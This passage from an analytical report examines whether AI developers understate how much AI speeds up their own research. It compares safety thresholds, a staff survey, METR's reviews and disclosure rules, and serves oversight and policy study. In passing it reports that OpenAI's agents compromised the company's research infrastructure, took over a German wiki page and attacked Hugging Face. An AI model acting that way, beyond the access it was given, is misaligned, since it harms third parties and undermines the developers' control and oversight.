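The paper also proposes that companies report computing costs as a share of research spending, a number they must already have. This data would allow a firmer estimate of the labour exponent than the one-third figure from 2024.

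Three of the five metrics have low or moderate sensitivity, so it is harder to explain their absence by the need to protect commercially sensitive information. But the paper may rate sensitivity too low. OpenAI hesitated before publishing perplexity, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. There are also practical obstacles, since trials need skilled people to work without AI and time-tracking software raises privacy concerns among staff.

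The paper warns that if AI working alone outperformed teams that included people, the result could stir public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. A company with such a result would have a reason not to publish it. The paper also notes that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their own reputations, so a survey of them could give too low a figure even at a company that wanted an accurate one. For metrics too sensitive to publish, it suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

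The figures the companies publish are hard to compare. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, while OpenAI reports agent runtime per human workday. Converting one into the other would require Anthropic's staff hours and its agents' actual running time. Anthropic also says that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. OpenAI's report has no equivalent share.

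Anthropic urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements (Yeni Şafak, *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*) and says they could reproduce its method (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Google, Meta and xAI have published nothing comparable. Google's figures cover only code, and it has published no index of research tasks, no success rates by task length and no breakdown of what its agents do.

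Google, Meta and xAI publish no figures on automated research. Their figures may be unimpressive, or high enough to alarm a regulator. AI writes most of Google's new code, so the company probably has something to report about research. Meta and xAI disclose even less. An understated speedup would be hardest to detect at these three companies, because outsiders cannot check a threshold finding against published research figures.

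## How safety documents judge research speedup

If the narrow form of the understatement hypothesis is right, safety documents are where a company would judge doubtful cases to fall below the threshold. Anthropic publishes enough of its reasoning for outsiders to look for this. METR has reviewed that reasoning twice, with some unpublished material the first time and much more the second. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's.

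### What each threshold measures

Anthropic changed its test during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 said a model reached the AI R&D-4 level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A higher level, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of progress. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had a single threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

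*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the second route in more detail, based on the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

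The first route is now much harder to meet, because the model has to replace the whole research staff rather than one junior member. The timing looks suspicious, since Anthropic made this change at about the time it was finding the old level difficult to rule out. But crossing the old level would have required only a security standard that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written case on the risks from a misaligned model, which Anthropic chose to publish anyway.

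The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of AI research capability. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels, one for acceleration and one for automation.

| | Speedup route | Replacement route | Baseline | Who decides |
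|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (for Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to a skilled engineer assisting every researcher | None | The same researchers in 2024 | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
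| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist | Pace of progress in 2024 | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Historical rates | Internal governance councils |

Honest companies with identical research could therefore publish different findings. If AI doubled what each researcher produces, as a very good assistant might, that could be enough for OpenAI's High level. But with computing power fixed and a labour exponent of 0.5, research would go only 1.41 times as fast, well short of both Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold Critical level.

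The baselines also leave different amounts of room for judgement. OpenAI compares with a fixed year, whereas Anthropic has to decide when AI began to contribute much and when progress before then was fastest. Google DeepMind's word "substantially" leaves the most room, although an earlier version of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

In every case, people who work for the company make the decision. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another internal team criticised it, and Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's periodic risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

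### Findings and announcements side by side

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex rated the model below the High level for self-improvement in February 2026, and Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro reached neither of its own levels in that area. Anthropic has published findings more often, and several came out close in time to the public claims about how much work AI does.

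| Date in 2026 | Threshold finding or estimate | Public claim |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 has not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but is in a "gray zone" | |
| April | Progress has sped up with Mythos Preview, because of human research | |
| June | | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code |
| 24 July | Opus 5 has not crossed; no sustained doubling attributable to AI | |
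| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 speeds up research "in line with current trends" | |
| 6 September | | OpenAI has an automated research intern |
| 17 September | | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development |
| Later in September | Speedup of at least 1.5x in the Opus 5.5 card | |
| Early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold | |

The June claim and the July finding measure different things. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic described AI's help as a meaningful acceleration, substantial on specific, well-defined tasks but short of a sustained doubling of overall progress. It said the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. The card also directed readers to the June essay for Anthropic's published internal measures. A company trying to keep regulators from connecting its safety findings with its advertised figures would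 have had no reason to include that link.

The two September statements from Anthropic are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model remains well below the capability of its human researchers. Sixteen days later, Anthropic published the index showing that Claude led 26% of the work. Both can be true, since a model may do most of a task under supervision and still be a poor replacement for the supervisor. The phrase "in line with current trends" is more misleading. The index had risen from under 1% in six months, so a model could be in line with the trend while research was speeding up quickly.

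The July card has a similar weakness. Anthropic tracks progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 5 scored 162.1, above the straight line Anthropic had fitted to its models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it did not see a further change in slope beyond the one that began with Mythos Preview, though it called the picture inconclusive. A reader who notices only the lack of further acceleration could miss that Anthropic was already reporting faster progress than before.

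Both cards also assess models that Anthropic was about to release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training an unreleased model in July, another in August and September, and a third in September and October. A card can therefore be accurate about its own model even if the company's researchers are already working faster with a better one.

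OpenAI's intern claim is compatible with a finding below High, though perhaps not far below. Its agents needed someone to step in during more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which a mid-career engineer usually would not. But the High level concerns the effect on researchers, and a researcher might gain as much from several mediocre assistants as from a single good one. The September announcement doesn't include a judgement of how many agent-workdays equal one day of a skilled engineer's work.

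### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February finding on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey because most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. In one test, models rewrite code to run faster, and Anthropic estimates that an expert would need 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools, more than double its result with the standard ones. A score below 0.60 on a separate set of research tasks would have let Anthropic confidently rule out AI R&D-4, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

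Anthropic had designed these as rule-out tests. A model that fails them is too weak to be dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be, so it made sense to look for other evidence once the model passed. The change also replaced fixed scores with opinions, which a company can influence more easily. By July, Opus 5 beat the thresholds on all but two of the tests, and Anthropic said its own experience using the model was the most significant factor in the finding.

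Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely" and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

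Anthropic had reason to question some of those answers, because several of the five had said elsewhere in the survey that the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it sped up their own work very little. But checking only the people who gave high answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of 16 people believe that a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. Six people then say that the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. Contacting those six lowers the count to three, which is one too few, because nobody contacts the believer who answered "unlikely" by mistake.

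The choice of participants also made the figures lower than those from earlier surveys. Those surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but for Opus 4.6 Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure maintenance. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Its sample was a reasonable compromise between these two problems.

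Even the original answers might not have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic hadn't set a cut-off in advance, but it expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most kinds of work, and five out of 16 is arguably not many. It also described its case that the model was below the threshold as weaker than for any previous model, and said there was a high probability that models in the near future could cross it. A company that settled doubtful cases in favour of lower estimates would have had reason to leave out those warnings.

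### METR's review of the February finding

Anthropic repeated the survey result in a risk report that month, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the argument for that conclusion. METR began the review in March 2026 and saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither.

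METR's most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would all have chosen that answer. The survey could therefore show that staff thought the model probably fell short of the threshold, but not that the risk was very low.

The survey's framing was a smaller problem. Anthropic named the survey after the safety level it might trigger, and told staff at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to give answers that made the model look less capable. It had the same concern about Anthropic contacting only the five people who gave high answers,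 since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, although it had seen only summaries.

METR also found two places where the risk report claimed more than the survey supported. One of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met, so the accurate result after follow-up was 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the risk report left out the word, which implied that staff had ruled out larger improvements too. METR expected Anthropic to correct both errors, and dropped the objections from the updated version of its review. Both errors made the model look further from the threshold, as expected under the narrow form.

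Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. As METR pointed out, progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original risk report alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the important fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. Unpublished material from Anthropic also pointed towards lower risk. So Anthropic had not been hiding evidence of a higher speedup from its readers, at least in what it showed METR.

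Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had reached a similar position on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series. He basically agreed with Anthropic's findings but thought the evidence in the card supported them only weakly. He would have been much less confident from the card alone. His confidence came partly from METR's time-horizon results and from assuming that Opus 4.5 wasn't a sudden leap beyond earlier models.

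thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought that Anthropic had been right about that model, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not get Opus 5 right. Taken together, these views show that Anthropic's documents had room for understatement: an inflated or deflated judgement could have passed through them unnoticed. They are also evidence that the early findings were correct, which weakens the case that Anthropic used the room.

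METR recommended that the survey use a larger sample and neutral wording, and that it either add a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1% or let respondents enter their own percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report other measures, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, because these could show acceleration earlier than an opinion survey.

### Who gets the credit for faster progress

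Anthropic's acceleration test requires the company to judge how fast progress is going and how much of the change is due to AI. The second judgement mattered most for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic acknowledged that its progress had sped up and credited the gains to human research, but it withheld the details, so outsiders could not check the explanation.

Even with the details, the answer depends on what "credit" means. Suppose a researcher thinks of the idea behind a better model, and AI agents write and run the experiments that show it works. The project takes six months instead of the year it would have taken without AI. If credit means having the idea, it goes to the researcher, but if it means speeding up the work, AI doubled the pace. The second meaning is closer to the threshold's purpose, because governments and safety teams have to respond to the pace regardless of who had the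 idea.

Anthropic can also withhold the evidence for reasons unrelated to regulation. It says in the Opus 5 card that it publishes little about its internal measures of acceleration "for competitive reasons". A description of the research that improved Mythos Preview would help a rival even more than those measures would. Commercial concerns therefore explain the secrecy as well as political ones do, so secrecy alone can't distinguish candour from the narrow form.

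### What METR found with internal data

METR's second examination lasted 11 weeks and covered Anthropic's research speedup as a whole. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and access to its researchers. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026 and that AI's contribution had grown over time.

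thezvi reports that the estimate was about 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models, and rose to about 1.9x once METR added recent unreleased internal models. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump with no change in the underlying rate. This is another reason a system card for one public model may give a lower figure than the company's current research would justify.

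METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Nine days after that date, Anthropic published its finding that Opus 5 had not crossed it. This is the clearest disagreement so far between one of Anthropic's findings and an outside reviewer who had seen internal evidence, and it is in the direction that the narrow form predicts.

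It is still some way from proof. "Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and METR's estimate of 1.9x is so close to the threshold that small choices can put the estimate above or below it. The first row below is METR's estimate, and the other rows apply invented adjustments to it.

| How the company applies the test | Speedup to compare with 2x |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate as it stands | 1.9 |
| AI was already adding 10% to progress in METR's baseline period | 2.1 |
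| The fastest stretch before AI was 20% faster than METR's baseline | 1.6 |
| Only AI's part counts, and it is 60% of the extra progress | 1.5 |

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material, thinks the public report and Anthropic's policy show that the threshold has been crossed. She reads the policy as counting the whole acceleration as long as AI is a plausible cause. The Opus 5 card's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" suggests the stricter reading in the last row. Under that reading, Anthropic could be well short of the threshold on the same data. A company inclined to understate its speedup would prefer the stricter reading, but so might a careful company that wanted to be sure AI was the cause.

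In a passage Cotra quotes in her post, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The passage comes from its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The word "may" makes this a weak claim, but the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so a company that saw the crossing as imminent was already close to meeting the test by its own account.

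Anthropic did not dispute the main result of METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood under its own policy.

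A company that wanted to understate its speedup would take a risk by inviting METR to do a review. After one published code share, the earlier Bayesian example gave probabilities of 0.47 for candour, 0.47 for the narrow form and 0.05 for the broad form. If "plausible" means a 50% chance that the threshold had been crossed, a finding of "not crossed" raises the narrow form to 0.61 and lowers candour to 0.32. If a candid company would invite such a review half the time and an understating one a tenth of the time, the invitation raises candour to 0.70 and lowers the narrow form to 0.27. But if an understating company would accept the review 30% of the time, perhaps because it could redact the most revealing parts, the narrow form remains slightly more likely than candour, at 0.50 to 0.44.

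Outside expectations give less support to the hypothesis that developers understate speedups. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic's July report of a speedup below 2x was therefore not lower than what well-informed outsiders believed. A company that understates its speedup could use such estimates as cover, but they show that people without a motive to understate could reach the same conclusion.

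### How much to discount what staff report

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each newer model, although the polls covered different groups of people.

| Model in use | Who answered | Typical reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | 2x (median) |
| Models available in March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4x (median) |
| Mythos 5 | Staff in informal polls and interviews | About 6x (average) |
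| Most capable internal model, autumn 2026 | Staff in informal polls and interviews | About 12x (average) |

The last two rows come from METR's assessment, as The Indian Express reported it, and are a good reason to discount staff's own estimates. With computing power fixed and a labour exponent between 0.4 and 0.6, a research speedup of 1.9x needs a labour gain of only about 3x to 5x. Staff who report 12x would then be overestimating by a factor of 2.4 to 4. The true gap may be smaller, because the 1.9x is measured against a period when staff already had some help from AI, and not everyone uses the most capable internal model. Still, METR's estimate would have to be far off for the two figures to agree without a discount.

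Anthropic had good grounds for saying that the fourfold estimate from its 130 research staff was probably too high, because METR's trial had already found that programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. An honest company that took its staff's figures at face value would be more likely to mislead the public than one that reduced them.

But the finding depended on the discount, because at an exponent of 0.5 a fourfold labour gain produces a speedup of exactly 2x, and any reduction puts Anthropic under its threshold. The company could defend a small reduction and a large one equally well with its published evidence, and either would support the same finding. By the autumn the staff's estimate was 12x, which implies a speedup of about 3.5x at the same exponent. That estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the true speedup to be below 2x.

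Anthropic could make its discount easier to check by setting it before polling staff, using a group whose work it has also timed with and without AI, and then applying the same discount to every later poll. This would make it much easier to detect a company increasing the discount each time the raw answers approached the threshold.

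## Whether timing, lobbying and legal duties fit a motive to understate

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic declared in the second amendment to its S-1 that it had met its acceleration threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the first amendment, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it found that this model did not meet the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both findings can be true, because the card covers one model and the amendment covers where the company expects its research to go.

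The narrow form of the understatement hypothesis predicts that a company will avoid a finding of "reached" for as long as it can. In the earlier Bayesian example, such a finding raised the probability of candour from 0.47 to 0.84, on the assumption that an understating company would publish one only 5% of the time. That figure is too low for Anthropic, which was under pressure to report the finding. METR had just put the acceleration at 1.9x, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares using a document whose misstatements can make it liable to investors. If these pressures would lead a candid company to report "reached" 80% of the time and an understating one 40% of the time, the probability of candour rises only to 0.64, and that of the narrow form is still 0.32. The finding also rested on a judgement about future models, which would suit a reluctant company because it leaves every released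 model below the threshold.

### What a crossing costs

The finding would count for more if it had brought burdensome duties, which Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy could have imposed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not meet them. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, says the company's reason was that holding to the principle would not make the world safer if rivals carried on regardless. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

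The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its writer's personal views and not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had said that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Judging by this outline, a company that crosses the threshold mostly has to write and defend documents it was already producing, though it may choose to do more. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic is considering a further update to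 the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

When crossing a threshold has milder consequences, a finding of "reached" is weaker evidence of candour and a finding of "not reached" is less suspicious, because the company had less to avoid. In the earlier model, where a regulator acts above a level of 0.7, companies above that level hide only if the penalty is at least 0.495, so the example's penalty of 0.5 was barely enough. With half that penalty, full disclosure is the only stable outcome. Real penalties also include political attention, which no company policy can remove, and nobody has a good measure of how much Anthropic or OpenAI fears it.

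OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 gives some measure of how much safety restrictions can disrupt a developer's work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training, then restored it under heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Computing power for that kind of training fell sharply. The August restrictions on Astra, which followed the possible threshold crossing, were much less disruptive. OpenAI's published percentages imply that Astra's share of the computing power the company analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

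So OpenAI lost more training to an incident than to a possible threshold crossing. It has also been less forthcoming about incidents. Kahn writes that, in the week before the September research report, evidence emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. One undisclosed incident doesn't establish a policy of silence. But if OpenAI does keep quiet for fear of the consequences, it is more likely to do so about incidents than about its research speedup, which it was advertising that same weekend.

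### Calls for a pause and for compulsory tracking

A company that wanted to keep regulators away from its research speedup would not be expected to tell them that the process had begun. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint that the company published on 2 June, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". Anthropic's essay followed two days later. In September Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), wrote that he had "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. Each company attached a request:

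| Date in 2026 | Source | Request | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI, blueprint | Independent assessments that show policymakers the progress towards RSI | Federal law would override state laws on the same risks |
| 4 June | Anthropic, essay | A verifiable option to slow or pause frontier development | Other developers at or near the frontier must do the same |
| 6 September | OpenAI, research report | A duty on companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly | OpenAI doesn't specify the measure |
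| 6 September | Pachocki, essay | Compulsory safety standards for continued development | Nobody has yet agreed on the standards |
| September | Chan and colleagues, paper | Standard indicators, reported to governments and outside auditors | Strongest duties for companies at the frontier |

Anthropic's essay did not ask for a reporting duty, but what it did ask for would require developers to reveal more. They would have to verify that their rivals had paused, which Favaro and Clark admit is hard because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A credible pause would also need agreed rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, but note that such regimes took decades to build. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so. It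 thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would only change who is in front.

An offer with such demanding conditions commits the company to little for now. The essay's treatment of the future is better evidence against understatement. Favaro and Clark describe three scenarios, and in the mildest the trend stalls. A company that wanted to calm regulators would emphasize that one. Favaro and Clark include it "for completeness", call it unlikely, and say they worry more about the other two.

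Before OpenAI published its figures, its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) had raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as systems approach RSI. In a later policy post, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national regulation, with common testing, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards RSI. It also promised in September to keep publishing without any legal duty to do so, and it did at least once, in its November report.

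Endorsing a law still costs a company much less than obeying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tracking law would cost a company 10 units and that the company's endorsement makes the law two percentage points more likely. The endorsement then costs 0.2 units on average, so even a company that dreaded the law would endorse it if the goodwill gained were worth more than that. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), much of the commentary on the blueprint was about why OpenAI had written it. The institute's own markup of the text finds that the blueprint reads as a list of obligations when it is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, a duty to track RSI needs an agreed way to measure RSI, and a company can safely support a duty that can't begin for years.

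A company's position on a bill's reporting clause is better evidence of its motives than its support for the bill's purpose. According to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on the thezvi blog, OpenAI asks for federal rules modelled on a bill known as SB 315 and for an override of state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. The blueprint would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an urgent priority. The state laws do little to make companies disclose research speedups, so an override would remove little of that information today, but it would prevent states from requiring more later. If Congress passed the override and weakened the tracking clause, OpenAI would have fewer duties than it has now, whether or not it intended that result.

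The wording of a tracking duty matters as much. OpenAI could satisfy a general duty to track progress publicly with the agent-workdays and success rates it already publishes, without reporting a speedup. Pachocki's proposal has a similar weakness. He wants voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy to develop into mandatory standards, and Kahn lists Google DeepMind's framework among those he would make binding. If the law adopted each company's own framework, Google would be held to a loose test of whether a model has "substantially" accelerated progress, while Anthropic's test would be a doubling of its pace.

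Google and Meta have taken less part in this exchange than OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 22 co-authors of the September paper that proposes compulsory indicators, one lists OpenAI as an affiliation, two list Anthropic, one lists Microsoft, and none lists Google or Meta. People co-author papers as individuals, so this is weak evidence about either company's view of the proposal. Their smaller part in the exchange matters mainly because a company that neither publishes figures on automated research nor asks for rules gives outsiders nothing to test its motives with.

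### Why a company might want the rules

A leading company may want rules because they bind its rivals. Favaro and Clark's main objection to a one-sided slowdown is that the least cautious developers would catch up. A slowdown that binds everyone avoids this, and it also keeps the leader ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Their own proposal puts the strongest reporting and auditing duties on the companies with the most capable systems, so it would burden OpenAI and Anthropic before most of their competitors. Hampering rivals is therefore a less convincing motive for supporting reporting duties than for supporting a freeze on development.

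Sincere concern can also lead a company to keep racing while asking for a binding rule. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 1, while a company that slows alone gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the joint slowdown. Racing while asking for a rule would look hypocritical but need not be. Pachocki makes a similar point when he writes that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. He also thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

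A company that wants binding rules, whether its reasons are selfish or not, benefits from evidence that AI research is accelerating, because that evidence strengthens the case for rules. If such a company distorts its figures, we would expect it to overstate speedups rather than understate them.

Investors also give developers a reason not to understate speedups. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It published the essay containing its figures on code three days later. Fortune (2026) remarked that the company, then worth almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. We can't tell from the dates whether one event prompted the other. But American securities rules restrict promotion before a share sale, so companies usually become quieter at this stage. Anthropic therefore had a respectable reason to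 publish nothing about its internal productivity, but it published the figures anyway.

Anthropic's S-1 became public in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That gives investors a direct reason to want a high research speedup. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger to investors and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Other readers found plenty of warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes one expert as saying that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

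If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic gave policymakers and investors different accounts of the danger but told both that AI was speeding up its research. The filing's legal status gave Anthropic another reason to overstate rather than understate, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out but have much less to complain about if it warned them of one that never materialised. In a doubtful case, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have preferred "met" to "not met". The November finding may therefore have declared a crossing slightly too readily, so it can't be used as proof of candour in the system cards, where the legal pressure is different.

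OpenAI's timing is harder to explain as an attempt to please anyone. It published on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, which usually means less coverage. But this was only days after it began to roll out the first model it had rated critical for cyber risk, and weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Political attention to the company was high. OpenAI announced success even though it graded its own result and could have reported falling just short, which few outsiders could have contradicted.

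### What the law requires companies to disclose

What outsiders know about AI-driven research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that the new transparency laws do not focus on indicators of how far companies have automated research. Chan and colleagues reached a similar view eight months later, citing California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They concluded that existing mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

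OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as the California law requires, and also serves as the public summary that the European code expects. The risks it names include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Automated research could contribute to loss of control, so the subject isn't entirely absent. But a company can describe how it manages a risk without disclosing the speed of its research, and the rules as Chan and colleagues describe them would not require that disclosure.

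A company with no duty to publish a speedup has less need to understate one, because it can avoid an alarming figure by publishing none, with no risk that staff will later expose a false number. Anthropic and OpenAI took on additional risk by publishing their measures, which counts modestly in their favour. Google, Meta and xAI have said nothing about automated research. The hypothesis as worded doesn't cover silence, although silence may have the same effect on a regulator as understatement.

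If a new law required companies to report AI research speedups, a company worried about its figure could no longer stay silent and could only hide the speedup by understating it. Legislators could limit this by specifying indicators that depend less on judgement than a staff poll does, such as the split of research spending between staff and computing power. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider placing independent evaluators inside some companies, and compare this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, who work at American nuclear plants.

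Toner and colleagues report that experts who expect rapid automation and those who expect an early plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so even good new data may not change either group's view. A regulator with full access to a company's records could therefore disagree with the company's judgement of AI's contribution even if the company had understated nothing.

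Securities law has been more effective at making such information public, though by accident. The November threshold finding became public through a share offering, and companies that are not selling shares have no comparable occasion for disclosure. Alphabet and Meta are already listed and must warn investors of material risks, but a research speedup in one part of a very large business may never be important enough to count as a material risk.

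### What people with inside access have said

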